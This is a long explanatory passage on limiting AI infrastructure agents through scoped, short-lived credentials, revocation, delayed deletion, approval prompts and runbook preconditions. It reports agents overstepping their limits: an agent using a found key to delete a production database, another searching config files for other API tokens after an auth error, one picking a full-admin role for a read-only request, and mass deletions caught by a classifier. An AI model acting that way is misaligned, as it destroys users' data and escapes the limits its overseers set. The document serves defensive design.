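The company also has to keep some long-lived secret so that administrators can get in when the issuing service fails. That secret can be stored physically, where an agent can't reach it. *IAM advanced*, a guide to permissions on AWS, describes a setup in which the only such secret, the root credential of the company's main account, is "locked in a safe".

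### Temporary roles and session policies

AWS issues short-lived credentials through its Security Token Service. A company defines a role, like the one involved in the Cost Explorer disruption, and gives it a trust policy, which lists the callers that may take on the role, and an identity policy, which lists what the role permits. A caller on the list sends an AssumeRole request and, according to *IAM advanced*, receives an access key, a secret key and a session token, which expire together.

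One role usually covers many tasks, so it permits more than any single task requires. The caller can narrow it by including a session policy in the request. AWS explains that the session then has only the permissions that appear in both:

session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

Suppose the shop's role permits reading and deleting all 120 volumes. A session policy that covers only "backup-0417" limits the session to that volume. If someone adds "delete user accounts" to the session policy, the session still can't delete accounts, because the role doesn't permit it. A badly written session policy can leave too many of the role's permissions in place, but it can't add new ones.

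The shop's session policy might look like this, in AWS's format but with shortened names:

```json
{
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["ReadVolume", "DeleteVolume"],
    "Resource": "volume/backup-0417"
  }]
}
```

The policy allows two actions on one volume. It doesn't have to list the other 119 volumes, since AWS denies every request by default. The policy contains no expiry time, because the caller asks for a duration in a separate field.

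According to AWS's *API Operations*, a caller can write out one session policy and refer to up to ten stored ones, with a limit of 2,048 characters. A volume's full AWS identifier is about 63 characters long, so a written-out policy can list about 30 volumes by name. To cover more, the caller has to use a pattern or a label, which can match more volumes than intended.

Session policies are optional, and a caller that leaves one out gets all of the role's permissions. If the agent's harness can request sessions, a model with command-line access could request a second session without a session policy. The shop can prevent this by naming only its own issuing service in the role's trust policy. The agent then has to ask that service for permission to delete a volume, and the service writes the session policy.

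### How long these credentials last

Temporary credentials from AWS's *AssumeRole* last one hour by default, and callers can request anything from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Each role also has its own maximum, which administrators can set from one to 12 hours, according to AWS. Requests that exceed the role's maximum fail.

AWS sets a tighter limit of one hour for role chaining, which means using one role's credential to take on another role, according to its *durationSeconds*. This would affect an agent on a cloud server if it already has a role for reading and takes on a second role to delete something. *What is the maximum duration of an assumable role session*, from the smaller cloud provider Vultr, gives the same minimum, default and maximum session lengths.

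These limits allow a 12-hour session, which is longer than most working days. A company that never sets a duration gets the one-hour default, and an agent can run hundreds of commands in that time. Even the 15-minute minimum is far longer than a deletion takes, so the token usually remains valid after the agent finishes its task.

### Proving identity to other systems

AWS roles are not enough if the shop's agent runs outside AWS or has to work with other companies' systems. A draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists standards that could apply to agents. Most of these predate AI agents, and companies already use them for ordinary programs.

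OpenID Connect lets one organization's systems accept identity tokens signed by another. For example, GitHub can run automated jobs for a software project and give each job a signed token that names the project. The job sends this token to AWS, which verifies the signature, checks the role's trust policy and returns a temporary session. The job never holds an AWS key. The trust policy has to name the project because GitHub signs tokens for its other customers too.

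SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives an identity to each running program (workload) on a company's own machines. SPIRE, the software that implements it, checks facts that the program can't easily fake, such as which machine it runs on and which system account started it. If these match an entry that an administrator has made, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or token. The credential establishes only which program is calling, so the company still needs a policy that determines what the program may do.

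OAuth is a standard for issuing authorization tokens, and its token exchange extension lets a program trade one token for another. Suppose an engineer at the shop asks the agent to investigate a slow database. The agent receives a token that represents the engineer and exchanges it for one the database accepts. The new token can name the engineer as the user and the agent as the party acting for them. The database's log can then show both, which it can't do when an agent borrows the engineer's session.

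The standard lets the issuing service decide how much the new token permits, so the exchange doesn't automatically narrow access. A careless configuration could replace one broad token with another. Booth and colleagues still treat this kind of delegation as an open problem. They ask how to handle agents that act "on behalf of" someone, and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions.

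The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way of connecting language models to tools. According to Booth and colleagues, it mainly uses OAuth to authorize agents, and its specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. A company that gives its agent a storage tool through MCP can therefore limit the tool's tokens as it would any other OAuth token. OpenID Connect, OAuth and SPIFFE all let whoever runs the issuing service set a token's exact lifetime.

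Many databases have their own user accounts and passwords, so companies often handle them differently. For each task, a program such as HashiCorp's Vault can log in to the database as an administrator, create an account with a random password and the permissions for that task, and pass the login details to the harness. It deletes the account after a set time. Because each task has its own account, the company can tell the tasks apart in the database's log. The company still has to protect the administrator password that the program uses, although the agent no longer has access to it.

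### What scope, expiry and a separate identity each do

Companies often introduce these three properties together, but each protects against a different problem.

Scope limits what a single call can damage. If a token covers only "backup-0417", the agent cannot use it to delete the orders database. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber security agencies, gives an invented example of a scope that is too wide. A company uses an agent to install security updates and gives it write access to the whole file system. An insider asks the agent to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The deletion would have failed if the agent had write access only to the folders that updates change.

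Expiry limits how long a leaked or forgotten credential works. If the shop's backup key had lasted 15 minutes, the copies on the laptop and in the runbook would have been harmless long before any agent found them. But expiry does little to stop a mistake by the agent using the credential. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. At that pace, an agent with a 15-minute token for all 120 volumes could delete 100 of them before the token expired.

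Giving each caller a separate identity shows who acted and lets administrators revoke one caller's access without affecting the others. If the agent, the backup job and two engineers share a key, revoking it locks out all four. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates. They also want companies to keep a register of agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent not on the register.

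The identity in an audit log doesn't always show what caused an action. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent to approve payments. The log looks legitimate because the agent did approve them.

### How revocation works

Revoking a credential means ending it before it expires, and how quickly this takes effect depends on the receiving system. If the system checks each request with the issuing service, an administrator can cut off a token almost immediately. Many systems instead check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster and works even if the issuing service is down, but they may accept a revoked token until it expires. With a 15-minute token, the delay is at most 15 minutes.

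Administrators on AWS can end role sessions early by adding a rule that denies every session issued before a certain time. The rule also cuts off other tasks using the same role. Administrators can separately stop the agent from obtaining new sessions by removing it from the trust policy.

A program that checks an agent's permissions only at startup may keep allowing requests after those permissions change. An attacker can exploit what the Australian Signals Directorate calls a stale "allow" decision. The agencies recommend a fresh check for every request. This slows each request slightly and makes the agent depend on the checking service, so the company has to keep that service running during an outage.

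### A 400-day key and a 15-minute token

In the invented shop, the old backup key has been valid for 400 days and covers all 120 volumes, while the new token lasts 15 minutes and covers one volume.

| | Static key | Short-lived token | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 400 days, or 576,000 minutes | 15 minutes | 38,400 times |
| Volumes | 120 | 1 | 120 times |
| Volumes × minutes | 69,120,000 | 15 | 4,608,000 times |

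The last row counts "volume-minutes", the number of volumes a credential can reach multiplied by the number of minutes it works. This measures the opportunity for harm, not its probability, so the token does not necessarily make a disaster 4.6 million times less likely.

For one thing, the comparison sets 400 days of the key against a single token. If the agent needs 20 tokens a day, it uses 8,000 tokens in 400 days, or 120,000 volume-minutes. The reduction is then 576 times, which is still large, but the shop reached that figure by changing one assumption about how busy the agent is.

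A shorter lifetime helps a great deal against leaks, because an attacker might find a leaked key on any of the 400 days. It helps less against an agent's own mistakes, which happen while the agent is working and its token is valid.

The volumes also differ in importance. The one the token covers could be a spare copy or the database that holds every customer's order. Multiplying by 120 ignores this difference.

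The chance of harm depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful and how often the credential permits it:

P(harm) = P(harmful attempt) × P(credential permits it | harmful attempt)

A narrow scope reduces only the second factor, and how much it does so depends on the kind of mistake. If an agent means to delete "backup-0417" but types another volume's name, the deletion will almost always fail because the token covers only the intended volume. But an agent following a stale runbook may request a token for the wrong volume, and that token will allow the deletion.

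### Reading by default, writing for one task

Least privilege requires a company to know what access its agent needs, but an agent that investigates faults doesn't follow a fixed path. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply the principle when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Scoped credentials work partly by separating diagnosis from change. During diagnosis, nobody knows in advance which logs and settings the agent will need to read, so it gets fairly wide but read-only access. Once it has found a remedy, it can name the action and the resource, and an issuing service can create a credential that permits only that action on that resource.

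AOI, an experimental system for repairing cloud services, divides the work in this way. As Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, describe it, three of its agents have different powers:

- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but never runs a command itself.
- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing the running programs or fetching their logs.
- The Executor makes changes. Its commands have to match a whitelist of 47 patterns, and it can ask the Probe for one more check before it acts. AOI logs everything it does.

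A fourth agent, the Compressor, shortens the output of the commands, and the Observer sees only the shortened version.

In one test, most of the services in a hotel reservation system had stopped working. The Probe found that three databases were waiting for storage, and that a storage definition they needed no longer existed. The Observer called the Executor only after these findings. The Executor recreated the definition, deleted the three stuck storage requests and restarted the services. The Probe confirmed that all 12 were running. The repair took 19 minutes.

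The Executor's deletion was safe because the stuck requests had never received any storage and so held no data. But a whitelist of command patterns may not distinguish a stuck storage request from one that holds a live database, since the command to delete either has the same form. A credential limited to deleting the three stuck requests would have protected the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that injects faults into real clusters of servers. The tasks included detecting, locating and repairing faults. The researchers compared AOI with STRATUS, which can undo its own changes, and with the benchmark's simple reference agent.

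| Model and system | All 86 tasks | 13 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reference agent | 14.7% | 1 of 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 43.0% | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 58.1% | 7 of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reference agent | 57.0% | 10 of 13 |

Yang and colleagues attribute much of this gain to separating reading from writing. They report that STRATUS sometimes attempted a repair too early and made the fault worse, while AOI had to gather evidence first. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because AOI also has a different memory and the Compressor, and no test removed only the separation. The best repair result came from a stronger model in the reference agent, which has no such separation. The researchers also measured how many tasks each system solved, but not how often it made a harmful change.

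The results suggest that splitting the work doesn't have to make an agent less capable, a common worry about restrictions. They are weaker evidence about credentials, because AOI enforces its roles in its own software and the paper describes no separate credentials for the Probe and the Executor. If a bug in AOI let the Probe run a delete command, nothing in the published design indicates that the servers would refuse it.

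The shop could use credentials to create the same split. The harness would run the agent's investigation with an automatically renewed, read-only token for all 120 volumes. To delete "backup-0417", the agent would send a request to the issuing service, which would give the 15-minute token to a separate program. That program would accept a volume name, delete the volume and return the result. The model could not use the token for anything else, because the token would never be on a machine where the model can run commands.

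Read access needs limits too, because an agent that can open every file may find a key with wider permissions than its own, as the agent at PocketOS did. Scoped, short-lived credentials also slow urgent repairs if company policy requires a person to approve every change.

### What security bodies advised in 2025 and 2026

Security bodies broadly agree on this approach, and most of what they have published is advice.

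The most detailed guidance for agents is a joint document by agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by the Australian Signals Directorate. The US agency CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It recommends "just-in-time" credentials, issued when needed, for privileged or high-impact actions. It also lists steps that companies should take before they introduce agents, including replacing static secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

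AWS's role sessions don't quite meet that standard by themselves, because they end at a set time and not when the agent finishes. To follow the advice exactly, a company would have to revoke the session after each task. Otherwise, it would have to accept up to 15 minutes of unused access.

The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which correspond closely to AOI's Observer, Probe and Executor. They say that agents must not change their own privileges. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Their examples of actions that need a human checkpoint include resetting systems and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

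The guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than the practice of companies such as Google. An agent that repairs production databases is hard to fit into that category, however narrow its credentials are. A company that deploys one anyway can still follow the rest of the guidance.

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications that includes "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). Descope, a company that sells identity software, quotes the list's advice to issue "short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens per task" and to give each agent its own identity. Descope adds that each of the ten risks has at least one remedy related to identity. That may be accurate, but Descope has a commercial interest in the claim.

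NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They propose a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence that would build working examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide. One possible example covers agents that develop and deploy software, which is close to the work of an infrastructure agent. The project would start with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

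The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk scheduled for November 2026. Galluzzo co-wrote the paper, and the announcement still describes the project as planned.

None of these documents is binding. The joint guidance is general material by its own description, and in July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) only urged organizations to review it. OWASP has no power to enforce its list, and NIST's paper sets no requirements. Developers have to follow the MCP specification's rules only if they want their software to conform to it. A customer or an insurer could make any of this advice binding by writing it into a contract.

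A company can ignore the agencies' advice about temporary credentials, but AWS enforces its limits on role sessions in software, so it will not issue a 13-hour session.

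## What can still go wrong with a narrow, short-lived credential?

Suppose the online shop has revoked its old backup key and now issues its agent a 15-minute token for each deletion. The shop can still lose its orders database, and the tokens have drawbacks that the old key did not.

### When the token permits the wrong deletion

At the speed of the PocketOS deletion, an agent could make a hundred deletions with a 15-minute token and six with a one-minute token. Protection against an agent's mistakes therefore has to come from limiting the token's scope.

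A credential's scope can also be wrong. The agent reads "Delete the volume 'orders-db-old'" in the stale runbook and asks the issuing service for a token to do so. The shop's policy lets the agent delete retired copies, and "orders-db-old" is still listed as one because the migration team didn't update the list either. The service therefore issues a token that only permits deleting that volume, which holds the live orders database, and the log shows a properly authorized request.

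The narrow scope doesn't prevent this deletion, because the runbook determined both what the agent attempted and what it asked permission for. The other 119 volumes are safe, but this is the one the shop needs most. A vague runbook could lead to the same result. Ji and colleagues found that agents often guess when an instruction doesn't identify its target, and an agent that guesses before requesting a token will get a token for its guess.

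The shop can reduce this risk by having the issuing service look for recent writes to the volume before it grants a deletion token. It could also check the runbook before the agent acts on it.

A check can become outdated before a program acts on it. A large AWS outage in October 2025 began this way, without any AI agent, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Several copies of a program maintained the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but was delayed before applying it. Another copy then applied an even newer list. The first copy overwrote that with its old list, and a clean-up process deleted the old list, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses.

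A 15-minute token leaves a similar gap, because an engineer could start using a spare volume after the issuing service has checked it. To close the gap, the storage system would have to repeat the check when the delete request arrives.

### Renewal and expiry

If the shop renewed deletion tokens automatically, as it does the agent's read-only token, the agent could delete volumes at any time while the harness was running. The shop's records would show only 15-minute tokens, but in practice the agent would have permanent access.

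Renewed tokens are still safer than a static key if someone steals a copy. To limit the agent itself, the shop has to tie renewal to something that ends, such as an open ticket. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's safety gateway similarly verifies that an agent's action targets an open incident before carrying it out. The shop's rule would be weak if the agent could open tickets itself.

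A short-lived credential can also expire in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new volume, which takes 40 minutes, and its token expires after 15. The move stops partway, and the agent may look for another key. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking for permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic does not say what caused the error or whether the agent found a usable token.

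The simplest fix is for the harness to renew the token while an approved task is still running. The storage system can also return a more useful message than "access denied", such as "token expired, request a new one from the issuing service".

Claude Code's auto mode adds a further safeguard: a separate classifier model that allows or blocks the agent's commands. By default, it blocks searches of credential stores for usable tokens. The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a workaround. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user.

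### The work of keeping permissions narrow

Some providers do not offer scopes as narrow as the shop needs. On Akamai's cloud platform, for instance, a program needs the "volumes:read_write" scope to delete a volume, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume*. Its name suggests that the scope is a general permission to change volumes. Akamai warns that the deletion cannot be undone.

A company can work around a coarse scope by putting its own program between the agent and the provider. The program holds the broad token and passes on only certain requests, such as one to enlarge a volume. Google engineers described such programs, called safe proxies, long before companies used language models for this work. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) opens with an engineer who means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but shuts it down in a live one because of a typo or the wrong terminal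 window. A proxy can refuse that request whether it comes from a person or an agent. But the company has to build the proxy and protect the broad token inside it.

Even where a provider offers fine scopes, someone has to decide what access each task needs. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on secure systems, acknowledges that such controls take engineering time and reduce productivity. It advises companies to classify access by risk and concentrate on the most dangerous kinds. An administrative API that can delete data needs more protection than one that reads a single service's records. The chapter also recommends testing that a role can do its job and that it can't do more.

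People who find narrow permissions tiresome tend to widen them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and a further 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These settings govern a coding tool, not cloud credentials, but an engineer who gives a backup job full permissions so that it works the first time has much the same motive.

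Companies might hand the chore of writing policies to an agent, but the agent can also grant more access than a task needs. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but auto mode blocked it.

### Emergency access when the issuing service fails

A static key has an advantage during an outage because it works even if the service that issues short-lived credentials is down. In the October 2025 outage, AWS's Security Token Service returned errors and slow responses in one region for two periods of 88 minutes each. If an agent could not renew its credential, a 15-minute token would have expired early in either period, and a one-hour session would have expired before the period ended. Some people also had trouble signing in to AWS's web console.

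Expired credentials also prolonged the outage for some customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analyzing large amounts of data. When a Redshift server's credential expires without renewal, automation replaces the server. This is normally sensible, but AWS could not start new servers at the time, so the affected clusters could not answer queries while they waited for replacements. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's addresses.

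Companies therefore need another way to get access in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues describe a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the normal authorization system. It also skips some or all of the safety checks, so a typing mistake can do more damage than usual.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found that its emergency access was too restricted. Its engineers reach its systems through Cloudflare's own security products, so a network failure could cut them off from the tools they needed to fix it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare built backup authorization routes for 18 key services. It practiced using them in an April 2026 drill with more than 200 staff.

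Wider emergency access is useful in an outage, but it gives more people a way around the normal controls. The shop could limit this by keeping the emergency credential offline, alerting the whole team whenever someone uses it, and replacing it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team use its weekly meeting to review every emergency use from the past week's on-call shift. Teammates can recognize an unusual use, and repeated use for the same task is a sign that the normal tools lack something. The review may reveal little, though, because logs often show that someone opened an emergency session but not what they did in it. Barrett and colleagues also warn that reviews can become a formality and that emergency access can become routine.

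An infrastructure agent should not have emergency access that bypasses authorization. If it can use that access whenever a request is refused, it has no effective limits, and it could misjudge whether a situation is an emergency.

### Delayed deletion

Even with good permissions and careful emergency access, someone or something will eventually delete the wrong volume. A delayed deletion, or soft delete, takes the volume out of use but keeps its data for a set time so a person can undo the deletion.

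Railway extended its 48-hour undo window from the dashboard to the API after the PocketOS deletion, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups. Another user had already lost a volume after an API request on April 13, 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

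At PocketOS, a 48-hour window would have run from Friday afternoon until Sunday afternoon, leaving time to undo the deletion even if nobody had noticed it until customers reached the rental counters on Saturday morning. NetApp, a data storage company, keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, but a 12-hour window would have closed in the middle of the night, possibly before anyone noticed the deletion.

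The delay can interfere with legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user could not install a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted toward the storage limit. The reply was that users cannot force the deletion themselves. That restriction inconvenienced the user, but without it, an agent with the user's token could end the delay early.

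A delayed deletion can also look like a failed one. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a volume still listed after deleting it and kept repeating the command, although the first attempt had worked. The shop's agent might make the same mistake and delete another volume. After it deletes the first one to free space, the data stays on the disk during the delay, so storage remains more than 90% full. If the agent instead follows the runbook's last line, it pages the database team, who may then recognize "orders-db-old" while there is still time to restore it.

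### Backups that the agent cannot delete

A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if it survives that deletion. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for Postgres database users, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. If someone deletes the volume or the project, only copies exported elsewhere survive.

The guide includes a script that makes such a copy every night. It suggests storing the copies in a separate Railway storage bucket or with another provider, but its worked example creates the bucket inside the same project. An agent with a token for the whole account, like the one at PocketOS, might well be able to delete both the original data and the copies. The guide also suggests adding a step to remove old copies, so the backup job needs a credential that can delete backups. An agent that found this credential could delete all of them.

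The shop would be safer if it kept backups in an account at a second provider. The nightly job would hold a credential that can add copies but can't change or delete them, and the provider would automatically delete old copies after a fixed time. Then no credential within the agent's reach could destroy both the orders database and its backups.

Railway advises users to practice restoring a backup and to record how long it takes and how old the backup was. If the shop backs up its orders at 3 a.m. and loses the database at 5 p.m., it loses 14 hours of orders even if the restoration works. Delayed deletion avoids this loss, because undoing it brings back the data as it was at the moment of deletion.

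### Limits on the number of changes

A limit on the number of changes stops an agent from repeating a mistake quickly. The shop could allow one volume deletion per hour and page an engineer if the agent requests another within that hour.

AWS is adding a limit of this kind after its October 2025 outage. Its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, run automatic health checks and stop sending traffic to servers that fail. During the outage, some healthy servers failed the checks because their network settings had not yet arrived, and the automation removed too much capacity. The new limit, which AWS calls a velocity control, caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove when servers fail their health checks.

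Agents can make changes on a similar scale. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A limit on the number of changes could have stopped most of this without anyone having to judge what the commands were for. It would not have helped PocketOS, because a single deletion destroyed its database.

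### What a person can catch

Requiring a person to approve each action may be a weak safeguard, because people approve almost everything. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its August 2026 announcement gives a figure of 97%. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands that a careful user would also have approved, so these figures alone don't show how many dangerous commands people let through.

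In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode's classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

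The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They stopped just six commands that the classifier would have allowed, and requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers responsible for a live database might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The decline over a session is still hard to dismiss, because the testers had nothing to lose at the start either.

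In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Approval works best when the mistake is visible in the request. An engineer who asked for read-only billing access can see that a role with full administrative control is wrong. The prompt "Delete volume 'orders-db-old'?" contains no such clue, and an engineer who checks the runbook will find that it matches. Auto mode's classifier would not detect that the volume is live either. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the commands' results so that hidden instructions in them can't influence its decision. It might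 still block the deletion as irreversible, unless it treated the user's request to follow the runbook as consent.

The shop could add the volume's size, the time of its last write and the number of connected programs to the approval prompt. An engineer who reads "last write: 2 seconds ago" has a reason to stop. The shop could also ask for approval less often, and for a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

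After the Cost Explorer disruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This adds a second person who has not spent the past hour approving the agent's commands. How much that helps depends on what the peer knows. A colleague from outside the shop's migration team might look up "orders-db-old" in the same runbook. A peer who approves access in general, before the agent has chosen a repair, would not see the volume's name.

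### Google's safeguards for its own agents

Google combines many of these controls for the agents that repair its services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent handles a complex incident from start to finish. At level 2, an agent needs a person's approval before it carries out a repair, while at level 3 it acts without approval in well-defined situations. Agents start at level 2 and move up for a particular kind of incident only after their choices have consistently matched repairs that human experts verified as correct.

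The gateway that carries out the agents' repairs is called Actus, and it handles each request in several steps:

1. Actus turns the request into a specific plan, using tools from an approved list.
2. It performs a dry run, a simulation that predicts what the action would change without changing anything.
3. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it.
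4. It assesses the risk under current conditions. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at a quiet time but dangerous at peak hours.
5. If the risk is high or production is behaving unusually, Actus lowers a level 3 request to level 2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
6. After the action, it monitors the system to see whether the repair worked.

Google also requires limits on how fast agents can act, and automatic cut-offs that stop an agent stuck in a loop. Engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw level 3 permission everywhere. No tool must be able to take down production on its own, regardless of who calls it.

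This design limits the demand on engineers' attention by asking them to approve only the riskier actions, not every command. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also worry about fatigue in code review, where they expect line-by-line checking to turn into rubber-stamping as AI increases the volume of code. But Google has published no figures on how often Actus blocks a request or lowers its level, or on how many harmful actions have passed its checks.

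The shop's stale runbook could pass many of the same checks. The disk is full, so there is an open incident, and no other repair is in progress. A basic dry run would predict that one volume will disappear and storage use will fall below 90%, as the runbook says they should. The dry run or the risk assessment could stop the deletion only if it included the customers' orders still arriving on that volume.

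## How can a runbook be checked before an agent acts on it?

Deleting "orders-db-old" is safe only while the volume is a spare copy, and a program can check this against the live system just before the agent acts. Permissions, tokens and approval prompts mostly check whether the agent is allowed to delete the volume, so they can miss the runbook's mistake about what it is.

### Preconditions and stop rules

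A precondition is a statement about the system that must be true before a step runs. The shop's original runbook had no precondition for the volume itself. Suppose the engineer had instead written the deletion step like this, where "primary" means the copy of a database that accepts new data.

| Part | Text of the rewritten step |
|---|---|
| Owner | Database team |
| Last tested | January 12, in staging |
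| Preconditions | No program is connected to the volume. The volume is not the primary for any database. A backup less than 24 hours old exists in the separate backup account. |
| Action | Delete the volume "orders-db-old" |
| Expected result | Storage use falls below 90%, and customers can still place orders |
| Stop rule | If a precondition fails or a check gives no clear answer, change nothing and page the database team |

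After the migration, this page is as outdated as the original, but the agent finds the shop's order software connected to the volume and stops. The check works even though nobody updated the page, because it measures the volume's present state. The rule about primaries would catch a live database that had no connections, for instance during a restart. The backup limits the damage from a mistaken deletion if the other checks miss something, such as an archive that customers open once a week.

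The stop rule matters because agents tend to work around obstacles. An agent that needs "no active connections" could disconnect the order software and check again.

An agent can also misread a check. If it asks for a list of connections and the request times out, it has no list, which is easy to mistake for an empty one. As Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, describe it, Meta's agent system for investigating faults prevents this by labeling every result:

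| Result of the query | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Data | Possible evidence, once the system has confirmed where it came from |
| Valid but empty | Possible evidence of absence, but only for the target and time range of the query |
| Invalid or denied | Nothing |
| Timeout or other failure | Nothing |

In the shop's case, only a valid, empty list for the right volume would satisfy the first precondition. If the agent's credential doesn't let it list connections, the stop rule applies.

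The model may still skip preconditions that are only written down, so the team needs a program that checks them and blocks the deletion if any check fails.

### What a date can prove

The rewritten step includes the date somebody last tested it, but many runbooks give only the date of the last edit. An edit date is weak evidence that a runbook is still correct, because even fixing a spelling mistake updates the date. One of the outdated lines that Mehtiyev and colleagues traced remained through 13 edits to its file. An old date doesn't prove that a procedure is wrong, since it may still be right if the system hasn't changed.

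A test is more informative because somebody carried out the step and saw the result, but it applies only to the system as it was that day. If the shop tested the step in January and migrated in June, the January test no longer shows that the step works. The shop therefore has to record when it last tested the step and when anything the step touches last changed, and compare the two dates.

A runbook that passes a test in staging may still be unsafe in production. Staging may have its own "orders-db-old" that nobody migrated and that is still a spare copy, so deleting it there would do no harm.

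### Procedures as structured records

A program can't easily tell whether a runbook written as free text includes a stop rule. If the runbook is a structured record with fixed fields, the program can reject it when a field is empty.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, uses such records in an assistant for users of its data-processing platform. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each record contains a description of the problem, its root cause, the investigation steps, the resolution and the record's origin. Each step specifies what to inspect, what to do, and which observations decide whether to continue or stop. For the shop, a step could be to list the volume's connections and continue only if there are none.

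The origin field shows whether an expert wrote the procedure or a program extracted it from a particular support ticket. SiriusHelper includes this information in its answers, so an engineer who finds a mistake can trace it to its source and correct the record.

Shen and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 difficult tickets, and it identified the correct cause in 73. A version of the same general method that searched its sources repeatedly without ranking them or filtering the results identified 62. The experiment measured diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether structured procedures prevent harmful repairs. SiriusHelper's ranking could also make a stale procedure more influential. It ranks these procedures above internal documents, web pages and the model's own knowledge, and moves to lower-ranked sources when it needs more evidence. An outdated procedure that matches the error message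 would therefore come first.

### Procedures as code

The shop could also replace the written deletion step with a program. The agent would supply a volume's name, and the program would do the rest. In simplified Python, it might look like this:

```python
def delete_retired_volume(name):
    volume = storage.find(name)
    if volume.connections() > 0:
        stop("Programs are using this volume")
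    if volume.is_primary():
        stop("This volume is a live database")
    if volume.hours_since_backup() > 24:
        stop("There is no recent backup")
    storage.delete(volume.id)
```

The "stop" command ends the program and pages the database team. If a check produces an error, the program ends before it reaches the last line. That line identifies the volume by its permanent ID, so the program deletes the volume it checked even if somebody has since given its name to another volume.

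With a typed tool like this, which accepts only defined inputs, the model can't skip a check unless the agent has another way to delete volumes.

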